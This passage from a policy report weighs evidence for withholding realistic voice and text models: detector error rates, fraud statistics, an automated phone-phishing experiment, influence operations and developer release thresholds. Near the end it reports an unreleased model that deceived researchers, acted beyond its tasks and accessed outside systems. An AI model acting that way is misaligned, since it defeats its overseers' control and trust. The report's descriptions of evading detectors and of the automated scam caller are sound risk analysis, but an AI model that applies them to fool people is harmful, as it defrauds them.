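| 1 in 20, as the ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 4 in 5, about the share in the ASVspoof 5 test | 76,000 | 1,000 | 98.7% |

The equal error rate is 5% in every row, so a bank can't use it to work out what share of its alarms are correct. If 1 call in 1,000 is a clone, the bank would have to cut false alarms from 5% of real callers to about 0.1% before even half of its alarms were correct. That rate corresponds to the 99.9% accuracy OpenAI wanted from a text detector in 2019.

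An alarm that is right 2% of the time can still be worth having. A caller who sets it off is about 19 times more likely to be a clone than the average caller, and a bank can respond by asking another security question. A few thousand honest customers would each lose a minute. Freezing their accounts would be much harder to justify. A warning on a person's own phone is a difficult case because people who get dozens of false warnings for every real one will probably start to ignore them.

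Detectors are also more useful when something else has already raised suspicion. If a caller claims to be a relative and wants money within the hour, the chance of a clone may be closer to 1 in 20 than 1 in 1,000, and an alarm would then be right about half the time. AASIST analyses only four seconds of a call. Analysing the whole call could reduce errors too, but it would help less with errors caused by the phone line or background noise, which affect the entire call.

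All of this assumes the 5% error rate holds for the fraudster's software. If a bank's detector did as badly as AASIST did with Qwen3-TTS on the meetings, flagging 1% of clones and 17% of real speech, only about one in 17,000 of its alarms would be a clone.

### What a challenge result can justify

A good result in a competition like ASVspoof is evidence that one detector is better than another on a shared test, and that software can recognise speech from generators similar to those in the test. It doesn't show that detectors will catch speech from a new model. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) identifies unfamiliar generation methods as a fundamental problem for detection, along with the fact that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. New models are unfamiliar almost by definition, and a developer with a better way of generating speech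 has more reason than most to doubt detection results obtained on older models.

A developer that wants to rely on detection should run existing detectors on its model's output to estimate how much protection people would have on the day of release. It should also train a detector on that output, as Google did for AudioLM, to estimate how much protection people could have once defenders have trained their own. If existing detectors fail but the newly trained one succeeds, the developer has a good case for sharing samples and waiting a few months. If the newly trained detector also fails, waiting for better detection is less promising, and the developer needs another argument for release.

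Both tests should use the phone lines, compression and background noise that the detector will encounter, with a threshold chosen in advance. A developer should also publish the false alarm rate for real speech in each setting. Without that rate, AASIST's 92% detection rate for Qwen3-TTS on air traffic radio would look like a strong result.

Poor detection results should carry more weight than good ones. If a detector misses most of a model's ordinary output, it will probably do no better against someone trying to evade it. A high detection rate on ordinary output is less informative, because a fraudster can add noise, convert the file or keep making clips until one passes. Open weights make evasion easier, since users can also retrain the model or replace the part that produces the final sound.

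A detector also has to be in use where the deception happens. Google's classifier could recognise AudioLM's speech almost perfectly, but it would not help someone at home unless their phone or phone company ran it. Baroudi and colleagues conclude that requiring people to disclose synthetic speech is more dependable than detecting it afterwards. That may be true for companies that follow the rules, but a person who clones a voice to steal money has no reason to label the call.

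## Does failing to spot a fake lead to harm, and does withholding a model reduce it?

People in the United States reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, according to the FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency. If voices that fool listeners were already causing great financial damage, figures like these should reflect it. So far, official statistics link only a small part of reported fraud to AI, although victims who never notice a fake can't report it as one.

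### How much fraud involves a generated voice?

Nearly one in three fraud reports to the FTC in 2025 concerned an impostor. People lost about $920 million to fake government officials and nearly $1 billion to fake businesses. Among the fake businesses, fake banks caused the largest losses. The FTC's announcement gives no figure for generated voices.

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025. The table uses figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

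| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
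| All reported crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

"AI-related" covers chatbots, fake profiles and fabricated videos as well as voices. The only losses the FBI ties mainly to voice cloning are from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. They total over $5 million, or roughly one dollar in every 4,000 of reported losses. The FBI also mentions cloned voices in its descriptions of business and investment fraud but gives no separate figures for them.

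These numbers are probably too low, and the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing. Suppose victims recognised only one cloned voice in ten, and the other losses were counted elsewhere in the FBI's totals. Distress scams would then have cost about $50 million, still only 0.24% of all reported losses. For that share to reach 5%, victims would need to have recognised only about one cloned voice in 200. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, citing the gap between AI-related investment fraud and all investment fraud. That may be true, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because plenty of investment fraud works without AI.

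Victims can also wrongly blame AI. Grandparent scams are older than voice cloning, and a frightened person may mistake a stranger's sobbing for a grandchild's and later conclude that AI generated it.

A yearly total can also hide the risk of a few very large frauds. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) mention criminals who used synthesised executive voices to authorise transfers of more than $35 million, which is more than the FBI's figure for all AI-related business email fraud in 2025. Sharma and colleagues also collected 569 incidents of harm from generated voices, but warn that their work doesn't measure how common or severe such harm is.

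### Biden, Rubio and two other imitations

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording, and federal regulators later fined him $6 million.

The imitation of Biden's voice gave the message an authority that an ordinary robocall would have lacked. But the calls also displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, and listeners couldn't question a recording. The advice was odd, since voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, though that doesn't show how many people stayed at home. A human impressionist could have recorded the same script, so voice cloning probably helped mainly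 by making the imitation quick and cheap.

In June 2025, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left at least two of them voicemails, apparently made with AI. American officials described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. The FBI had warned in May that people were impersonating senior officials in a messaging campaign, so some recipients may have already been wary.

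Rubio's voice was easy to obtain and presumably easy to copy. The impostor still had to explain why a secretary of state was using an unfamiliar Signal account and then persuade a foreign minister to do something, and a listening test would not measure the ability to do either.

A more convincing imitation lasted longer before it failed. According to Sharma and colleagues, Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a live video call with someone who looked and sounded like the Ukrainian diplomat Dmytro Kuleba. The call raised suspicion only when the impostor asked politically charged questions about American elections and foreign policy. In a perception study that ended after the first minute, Cardin might well have been counted as fooled.

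Realism matters more when the recording itself does the damage. Police in Maryland arrested a school's athletic director accused of cloning the principal's voice to fabricate racist and antisemitic remarks. Sharma and colleagues describe how the incident escalated from harming the principal's reputation to putting people in physical danger. For the clip to do this harm, listeners only had to believe it, not hand over money or passwords.

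### Why people comply with a caller

Most of the listening tests described earlier end before the point where a scam victim would decide whether to comply. Bhatti and colleagues, for example, played only the opening of each scam call and didn't ask listeners for money or personal details. Their results therefore don't show how many listeners would have done what the caller wanted.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) directly measured compliance with voice phishing ("vishing"), though in a role-play. The researchers built an automated caller from commercial services: Google's speech recognition, OpenAI's GPT-4, a ready-made ElevenLabs voice and phone numbers from Twilio. They recruited 240 people through Prolific to play a secretary at a fictitious company, gave them invented company data, and had the system phone each of them three times.

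One call, at a random point in the order, was an attack. The system posed as another company's chief executive, an IT specialist or a personnel officer, and asked for the boss's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. Participants didn't know that the caller was a machine or that any call was malicious.

Of the 240 people, 124 (52%) gave the information away. The researchers varied how much they warned each group of 60. The counts for the last three groups follow from the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

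| Instructions | Gave the information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also, examples of what to protect | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| A stronger warning, and news of earlier phone attacks on the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Compliance fell by more than half while the system and its scripts stayed the same, so what people had been told to do accounted for much of the risk. The last group still gave away a lot, even though its members knew that criminals had targeted the company by phone.

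The results show that an automated caller can get information out of people, but it is hard to say how much the realistic voice contributed, because no group heard a human caller or an obviously robotic one. People may also give away a fictitious password more readily than their own. About 70% of the volunteers left before finishing, and those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative.

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers tried ten versions of a phone scam on 3,000 people at a university without warning them. The researchers found that a false caller ID, a cue unrelated to the voice, significantly helped to trick people into revealing their social security number. Because these people didn't know they were in an experiment, this is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than a role-play, though it predates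 the current generation of synthetic voices.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study that replicated such calls, points out that scammers can combine voice cloning with false caller IDs to call in a familiar voice from a trusted number. Better synthetic speech might matter a great deal in such a scam, because a stranger's voice coming from a daughter's number would give it away.

Other frauds don't need a voice. The FTC reports that complaints about government impostors rose 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages demanding payment for overdue road tolls. The messages use the name of a real toll programme and threaten late fees or suspension of the vehicle's registration. Anyone can type such a message, and a small, plausible debt with a deadline gives people a reason to pay before they check. A poor phone line can also hide the flaws in a crude fake voice, since people expect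 it to distort speech.

### Convincing text still needs readers

Propaganda has to reach people before it can persuade them. In the GPT-2 and GPT-3 experiments on opinion described earlier, researchers gave the text to every participant, so the results don't show how many people a real campaign would reach.

Reach can easily matter more than quality. If a brilliant message changes the minds of 10% of readers but only 50 people see it, it persuades five. A mediocre one that changes the minds of 1% persuades 200 if a newspaper puts it in front of 20,000. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

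OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that attempts to place false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than attempts to spread them through fake social media accounts.

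The Iranian campaign comes close to a natural experiment, because the same operators used ChatGPT for both long articles and social media comments. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish the articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that nearly 100 of these articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The comments, which the operators generated in batches, attracted few likes, views or replies. ChatGPT can write a fluent comment as easily as a fluent article, so the difference probably came from the outlets' existing audiences.

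Quality did matter for getting the articles published, because they had to satisfy editors, at least at outlets that reviewed submissions. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. So convincing text can help an article get distributed when a person decides what to publish. A test on ordinary readers wouldn't measure that effect, though a test on editors might.

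The Russian operators relied less on generated propaganda and mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Generating fake material was a minority of their work, but it included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. Unwitting local employees appear to have written much of the research that the operators' front organisation published.

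The Russian operators had their widest success when they posed as an education authority in Peru. They say they tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entry. The operators had found institutions that would act on an official request, and a quarrel between Ukrainians and Poles that others were ready to continue.

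Other campaigns didn't get that far. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese operation against American data centres and reports no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. According to LAist, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo argued in 2024 that AI increased the volume of propaganda and improved translation but didn't solve the problem of distribution.

OpenAI's evidence is valuable because the company can see what its users type, but it has an interest in showing that its product did limited damage, and it can't see campaigns that run on downloaded models. Follower counts are also a poor measure of how many people read an account's posts. OpenAI itself advised caution about the 17,000 followers of one account in an earlier campaign, because somebody had probably hijacked the account. None of this evidence measures how many people changed their minds.

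### The cost of doubting real recordings

A fake can do harm even when people reject it, if they then reject genuine recordings too. Müller and Choong's players, for example, wrongly rejected more real clips in 2026 than in 2021. People on the phone are presumably less suspicious than players looking for fakes, but a politician caught on tape needs only a few supporters to believe it is fake.

Sharma and colleagues gathered accounts of this doubt from people whose voices are easy to copy and people who deal with strangers. One public servant said that fake calls had gone from grainy and obvious to convincing within five years, and that they had made his wife panic several times. A job applicant worried about whether remote interviewers were real people and whether they might be collecting voices. These individual reports don't show how widespread the worry is, but fraud statistics don't include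 this kind of harm at all.

Withholding one model does little to reduce this kind of doubt, which depends on what people think is possible. A developer may even increase it by announcing that a voice is too realistic to release. But the announcement can also protect people, since warnings sharply reduced compliance in the vishing experiment. Whether the announcement does more good than harm depends on what people do when they are unsure.

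In that experiment, 48 of the 116 people who kept the information from the caller deferred the request, for example by offering to pass it to a colleague or asking for an email. Deferring is better than trying to judge the voice, because it also works against human impostors and delays a genuine caller only briefly. People can also learn to do this without access to any model.

### Who gains from publication

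*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. In this framework, how much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps them most in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves.

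They ask the same questions about defenders, and several more about solutions. A publication may prompt more people to work on a defence, but that achieves little if no good defence exists or the defence is too expensive to spread.

Software flaws usually do well on this test because the vendor can often write a patch within weeks of a researcher's report and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that critics of OpenAI's GPT-2 decision borrowed their arguments from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students who replicated the model, objected to a delay of several months because delays for software flaws often last only about a month.

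Shevlane and Dafoe describe a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. It worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of identity. That habit is useful nearly all the time, and it is harder to change than flawed code. Detection is only a partial solution, because checking calls could require surveillance and would flag some ordinary conversations. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

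The argument is persuasive for families but somewhat less so for institutions. A bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity with a single decision, and a company can require staff to call back before they transfer money. But a third of the most heavily warned participants in the vishing experiment still disclosed the information, so a written rule is a much weaker fix than a software update.

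The framework also suggests treating the parts of a release separately, because they help different people. A bank can learn from a demonstration alone that voiceprints are no longer safe. The trained weights add less to that warning, but they may be most of what an unskilled attacker lacks. This is a reasonable security case for publishing a convincing voice model's test results and samples while withholding its weights.

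Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the non-security benefits of publication, such as scientific progress. A developer could accept their analysis and still decide that these benefits justify release.

### When substitutes are available

Developers often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that a release adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore both arguments and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This guards against a series of releases in which each developer justifies its own by pointing to the one it expects next.

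A developer that withholds a model may encourage rivals to do the same if they have not yet published theirs. This argument is weaker when people can already download an equally good model, because nobody can recall the copies, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. Withholding an equivalent model then protects people only from criminals who wouldn't use the one already available.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

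harm avoided = yearly harm × increase the model would cause × length of delay × share of misusers without a substitute

The FBI's figure for reported losses to distress scams is $5 million. If a new open model would raise such losses by half, and every misuser depended on that model, a six-month delay would prevent $1.25 million in losses (5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1). If nine in ten misusers could switch to another tool, the delay would prevent only $125,000. If true losses were 20 times the reported ones, these results would rise to $25 million and $2.5 million. All the inputs except the $5 million are guesses, and the formula omits company fraud, harassment and sexual abuse. Even so, the availability of substitutes can matter about as much as very large errors in the fraud statistics.

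A model can lack a substitute because it is cheaper or easier to run than others, even if it sounds no better. The automated caller in the vishing experiment depended on four hosted services, any of which could in principle have cut it off. A single downloadable model that recognizes speech, generates replies and speaks them aloud would remove three of those points of control. The caller would still need a phone line, so telephone companies could prevent some of the harm that withholding a model is meant to prevent.

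A model like Block's Dessa could also fix a flaw in that system, which stopped processing incoming speech whenever it spoke. But in a role-play, the clumsier version had already succeeded with 77% of people who got no warning. A better voice had little room to raise that figure, so the larger danger from such a model may be many more calls at a lower cost per call.

Delay is most useful when somebody has a specific job to finish before release. In six months, a bank could retire its voiceprint system and an employer could train staff. It is much less clear how the general public would use the time, unless somebody pays for a campaign to teach people to hang up and call back. The FTC and its partners ran a campaign of this kind in June 2026, independently of any developer's release date, telling people what real officials and businesses will never ask them to do.

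### People who need a synthetic voice

Withholding a model also harms people who would have benefited from it, and crime statistics don't capture that harm. A young patient in Rhode Island got her voice back through OpenAI's Voice Engine because her doctors were among the company's few partners. Gated access can therefore preserve some of the benefit, but not for patients whose hospitals have no such arrangement.

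Leaving out the cloning component, as Kyutai did at first, is a poor compromise for these patients. Someone who has lost their speech may want their own voice back, which requires cloning it from an old recording.

Consent checks such as OpenAI's and xAI's make impersonation harder, but they require clear speech, so they can exclude people who come to the service because they can no longer speak clearly. A developer could let doctors or speech therapists vouch for these patients. This would take more staff time than an automatic check but would keep the protection for everyone else.

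## What evidence should count as a threshold for release, delay or restriction?

A developer willing to delay a model still has to decide which result would justify the delay. The developer can do this in advance by setting a threshold, which is the level of a stated measure at which the decision changes. OpenAI never published a threshold for GPT-2.

The table sets out five possible rules. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer adopting any rule would have to justify its own numbers.

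| Rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Chance | Restrict the model if a test shows that people's accuracy in telling its output from real material is within five points of chance |
| Increment | Delay the model if it lowers people's accuracy by at least five points compared with the best model anyone can already download |
| Detector gap | Delay the model if more than 10% of its output gets past both people and detectors, in the conditions where victims would meet it |
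| Deception task | Restrict the model if it gets at least ten points more people to comply with a harmful request than existing tools do |
| Observed misuse | Begin with limited access that the developer can withdraw, and widen it only if confirmed misuse stays below one user in 1,000 |

### The case for and against each rule

The chance rule is the easiest to apply. A developer can run the test in a few days before release, outsiders can repeat it with the same samples, and nobody has to make assumptions about criminal use. But the rule measures realism, which is usually the developer's goal and is a poor guide to harm. A voice used to read audiobooks could score the same as one used to defraud pensioners. Commercial voices already met this standard on short clips in 2025, so the rule would restrict many ordinary products.

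Its wording also gives developers a reason to run weak studies. The rule applies only once a test has shown that accuracy is close to chance, and a small test can't show that. A developer who wanted to release could recruit a handful of listeners and report an inconclusive result. A better rule would allow release only if a test shows that accuracy is above 55%. An inconclusive result would then prevent release, and the rule would also cover scores below chance, such as those for GPT-4.5 with a persona.

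Under the increment rule, the decision depends on how much a release would change. If people can already download a voice model that is almost as convincing, withholding a slightly better one protects few people. OpenAI reasoned this way about the last version of GPT-2. The main objection is that small increments add up, and a developer who considers only the latest one will miss their combined effect.

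Under the detector-gap rule, a developer may release a model that fools people if software catches what they miss. The best argument for this rule is that it gives a delay a purpose and an end. The developer shares samples, defenders retrain their detectors, and the developer releases the model once the detectors catch enough. However, if the rule is carelessly worded, a developer could satisfy it with a classifier that no bank or phone company has installed.

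A deception task comes closest to measuring harm, because it records what people do as well as what they believe. Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to three groups, one without AI and two with a model that the researchers steered, explicitly in one group and less explicitly in the other. They measured attitudes before and after, tested behaviour, and debriefed the participants. A voice developer could adapt this design to compare how many people comply with calls from the new model, an existing open model and a human caller.

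Researchers can't steal from participants, so such tests are always somewhat artificial. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In the vishing experiment, compliance varied so much with the warnings people got that a fixed pass mark would mean little. Comparing two models under the same conditions is more informative, but it takes many participants. If half the people called by the old model comply, a study needs about 310 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-percentage-point increase when there is no increase.

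Using observed misuse as evidence avoids guessing how a laboratory task relates to crime. The strongest case for relying on it comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. OpenAI thinks that many manipulation risks, including influence operations, are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring" and less well by testing models before release. This is plausible for propaganda, whose effect depends heavily on whether anyone sees it.

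By the time misuse is visible, though, some people have already been harmed. The rule doesn't work for open weights, because the developer can neither monitor nor recall them. A clean record in a small trial is also weak evidence. If none of 1,000 trial users misuses a model, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 misusers among a million users. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 trial users and no misuse. Even then, the result may not hold for the public, because the developer probably chose trial users who seemed trustworthy.

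### Marginal risk, step by step

The increment rule is a simplified form of marginal risk analysis. The full framework by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps, shown here for a model that can clone a relative's voice.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone scammer who phones grandparents and a government that imitates a foreign minister are separate threats.
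2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. People were running grandparent scams before voice cloning, and they can already download cloning tools.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal. These include bank checks on unusual transfers, call-backs and laws against fraud.
4. Show what the model adds. It might only duplicate what other tools do, or it might defeat a defence that works today.
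5. Consider how easily defences could adapt. A bank could stop accepting voices as proof of identity, and the model's output could help to train detectors.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly the model will become cheaper to run.

A listening test contributes only to step 4, and even there it may be weak evidence. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters, which can catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Similarly, if a bank calls customers back before every large transfer, a better voice clone may add little to the risk of fraud.

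The answer also depends on what open release is compared with. A developer can use the framework to compare it with hosting the same model, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, because users can get round its safeguards too. They acknowledge that the framework covers only known risks, and that it can identify a need for coordination without bringing it about. For instance, a voice model developer might conclude that phone companies are best placed to stop scam calls and still have no way to make them act.

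Judging each release by how much risk it adds can lead to what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose listeners can recognise the best public voice model 80% of the time, and each new release lowers that by three points. Every release passes a rule that allows drops of up to five points, but after ten releases listeners do no better than chance. According to the report, companies or regulators must first decide how much overall risk is tolerable, then judge each increase against that fixed level. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, so total risk doesn't have to rise with every release.

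A model can add little to what is already available even when the overall level of capability is high, as a 2025 biology test shows. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons before releasing it. The model scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading open rivals from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The increment over those rivals was small, but the best models in the comparison were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which would not count under an increment rule.

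The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would test open models according to how they compare with the best closed models. An open model that exceeded them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level would get standard tests, and one well below that level would get lighter checks. This is a sensible way to ration expensive tests. But the best closed models keep improving, so a capability that calls for an audit this year might get only a light check next year, although it would be no less dangerous in itself.

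According to the same framework, a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm an open model could do later, because users can retrain it. This also applies to voice models, since extra training made VoiceCraft noticeably more convincing.

Using a fixed baseline alongside the moving one would help prevent risk from slowly accumulating. Large developers already use fixed baselines for some dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold for helping novices make biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures additional harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. A voice developer could compare its model with the best one available for download today and with the best one from, say, January 2025. The first comparison would indicate what withholding the model could achieve. The second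 would indicate how much synthetic voices had improved overall, and so whether banks and phone companies needed to change what they do.

### One voice model under all five rules

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new voice model. Listeners tell its clips from real speech with 52% accuracy, compared with 54% for the best open rival. A detector catches 98% of the new model's clips in the laboratory but only 40% over telephone audio. Nobody has tested how well the model works for fraud.

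To apply the rules, we also assume that the listening test collected 2,000 independent answers for each model, half of them on real clips, and that listeners labelled 70% of real clips and 66% of the new model's clips as human. We assume too that the detector's false alarm rate is low and the same in both settings.

| Rule | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 52% correct, with a 90% confidence interval of about 50% to 54% | Restrict |
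| Increment | Two points less accurate than with the rival | Release |
| Detector gap | About 1% of clips get past both people and the detector in the laboratory, and 40% by phone | Delay |
| Deception task | None | Not enough evidence |
| Observed misuse | None | Not enough evidence, so begin with limited access |

The chance and increment rules lead to opposite conclusions from the same listening test because the chance rule compares the model with real people, while the increment rule compares it with a rival model.

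The increment rule's verdict is less reassuring than it looks. The 90% interval for the difference between the models runs from about −0.6 to 4.6 points, which only just rules out a five-point drop. With 1,000 answers per model instead of 2,000, it would extend to 5.7 points and the verdict would be "not enough evidence". More importantly, a five-point limit could never stop a perfect imitation of human speech, because listeners get only 54% right with the rival and their accuracy would fall by just four points. The two-point drop also means that listeners' sensitivity (d′) halved, from about 0.2 to 0.1. This close to chance, accuracy is the wrong measure of an increment, and a deception task would be much more useful.

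The detector-gap calculation multiplies the share of clips that fool people by the share that the detector misses. In the laboratory this is 0.66 × 0.02, or about 1%, and by phone it is 0.66 × 0.60, or about 40%. This assumes that clips that fool people are no more or less likely than others to fool the detector. The decision should rest on the phone result, because a scam call would take place by phone. A delay could help by allowing time to retrain the detector on phone audio, which might solve much of the problem. However, 66% of the clips would still fool people who have no detector.

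Neither of the other two rules can be applied without test results, so both need a default. Otherwise, a developer could avoid an unwelcome verdict by not running the test. For open weights, the default should be to delay release, because the developer can't undo it. Limited access is a reasonable default for a hosted model.

In this case, I would expect a careful developer to offer the model to vetted customers as a hosted service while testing it on a deception task and helping defenders improve their detectors.

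The developer should also set a date for deciding whether to release the weights. Withholding them indefinitely would be hard to justify when people can already download a rival model that is almost as convincing. The case for waiting would be much stronger without such a rival.

### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), but matching human writing was not enough to block a model. The framework graded models at four levels and allowed deployment only if a model was at medium or below with its safeguards in place.

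| Level | What the model can produce | Could OpenAI deploy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Yes |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source | Yes |
| High | Content as effective as a "country-wide change agent" | No |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No |

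OpenAI was prepared to deploy a medium-risk model even though it expected one to significantly aid typical scams. It compared the effect to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

In early 2025 OpenAI gave a medium rating to deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports. The *Deep research system card* describes a test based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters gave 3,000 scores for the persuasiveness of replies by the model and by people. A random reply from the model had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of outscoring a random human one.

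The model's score on this test seems better than "typical human writing". OpenAI reserved the description "far better than humans" for scores above 95%, but it is hard to see how any score on the test would identify a country-wide change agent. In two further tests, the model tried to get another model, GPT-4o, to hand over money or say a secret word. OpenAI acknowledged that real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise and distribute content, and on repeated exposure.

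OpenAI said its decision to keep the deep research model out of its API was separate from this work on persuasion, according to a correction in TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn’t bringing deep research to its API just yet*. The card had originally seemed to link the two, which would have made this a rare case of concerns about persuasion delaying a release, but OpenAI said it had worded the document incorrectly. It later offered deep research models through the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*.

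OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The new version tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, which is less than 2% of $200 billion, the low end of that range. A voice model is therefore very unlikely to reach that level through ordinary fraud, however human it sounds.

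OpenAI argued that many of the challenges of persuasion need society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on usage rules and misuse investigations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond but didn't think this excused OpenAI from its own responsibility. His objection is strongest for the old critical level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests would surely be dangerous enough to track, even if a lifelike voice alone is not.

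OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation again in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it calls its approach exploratory and doesn't set capability tiers like those for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The document also covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The $1 billion figure is still almost 30 times the $35 million in the executive-voice frauds mentioned earlier.

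Google moved in the other direction by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the April 2026 version keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in additional severe harm. A company representative told Axios that the tests include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google still labels the threshold exploratory and doesn't attach a number to "substantially". It recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

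Google's threshold has little to do with whether people can recognise AI. A chatbot that identifies itself as a machine could reach it by changing people's behaviour, while a flawless imitation of a newsreader might not change anyone's mind.

Both companies also consider what other developers have released. Google may judge that a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with weak safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after confirming that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must also judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. A voice developer that relies on the increment rule could usefully adopt similar conditions, since they make it harder to lower standards quietly.

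OpenAI has acted on thresholds in other areas. Its framework called for halting development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach that level. Another unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and required stronger safeguards.

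Later that month OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. These are alignment failures, meaning the model didn't behave as its developer intended, and are unrelated to whether people could tell its output from human work. The decision is good evidence that a large developer will cancel a release over test results, but OpenAI didn't publicly explain where the bar was, much as with GPT-2.

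### What a threshold has to state in advance

A developer can avoid that problem by publishing six details before running the test. The table gives an example for the invented voice model.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | 400 adults under 65 and 400 aged 65 or over per caller type, with separate results for each age group |
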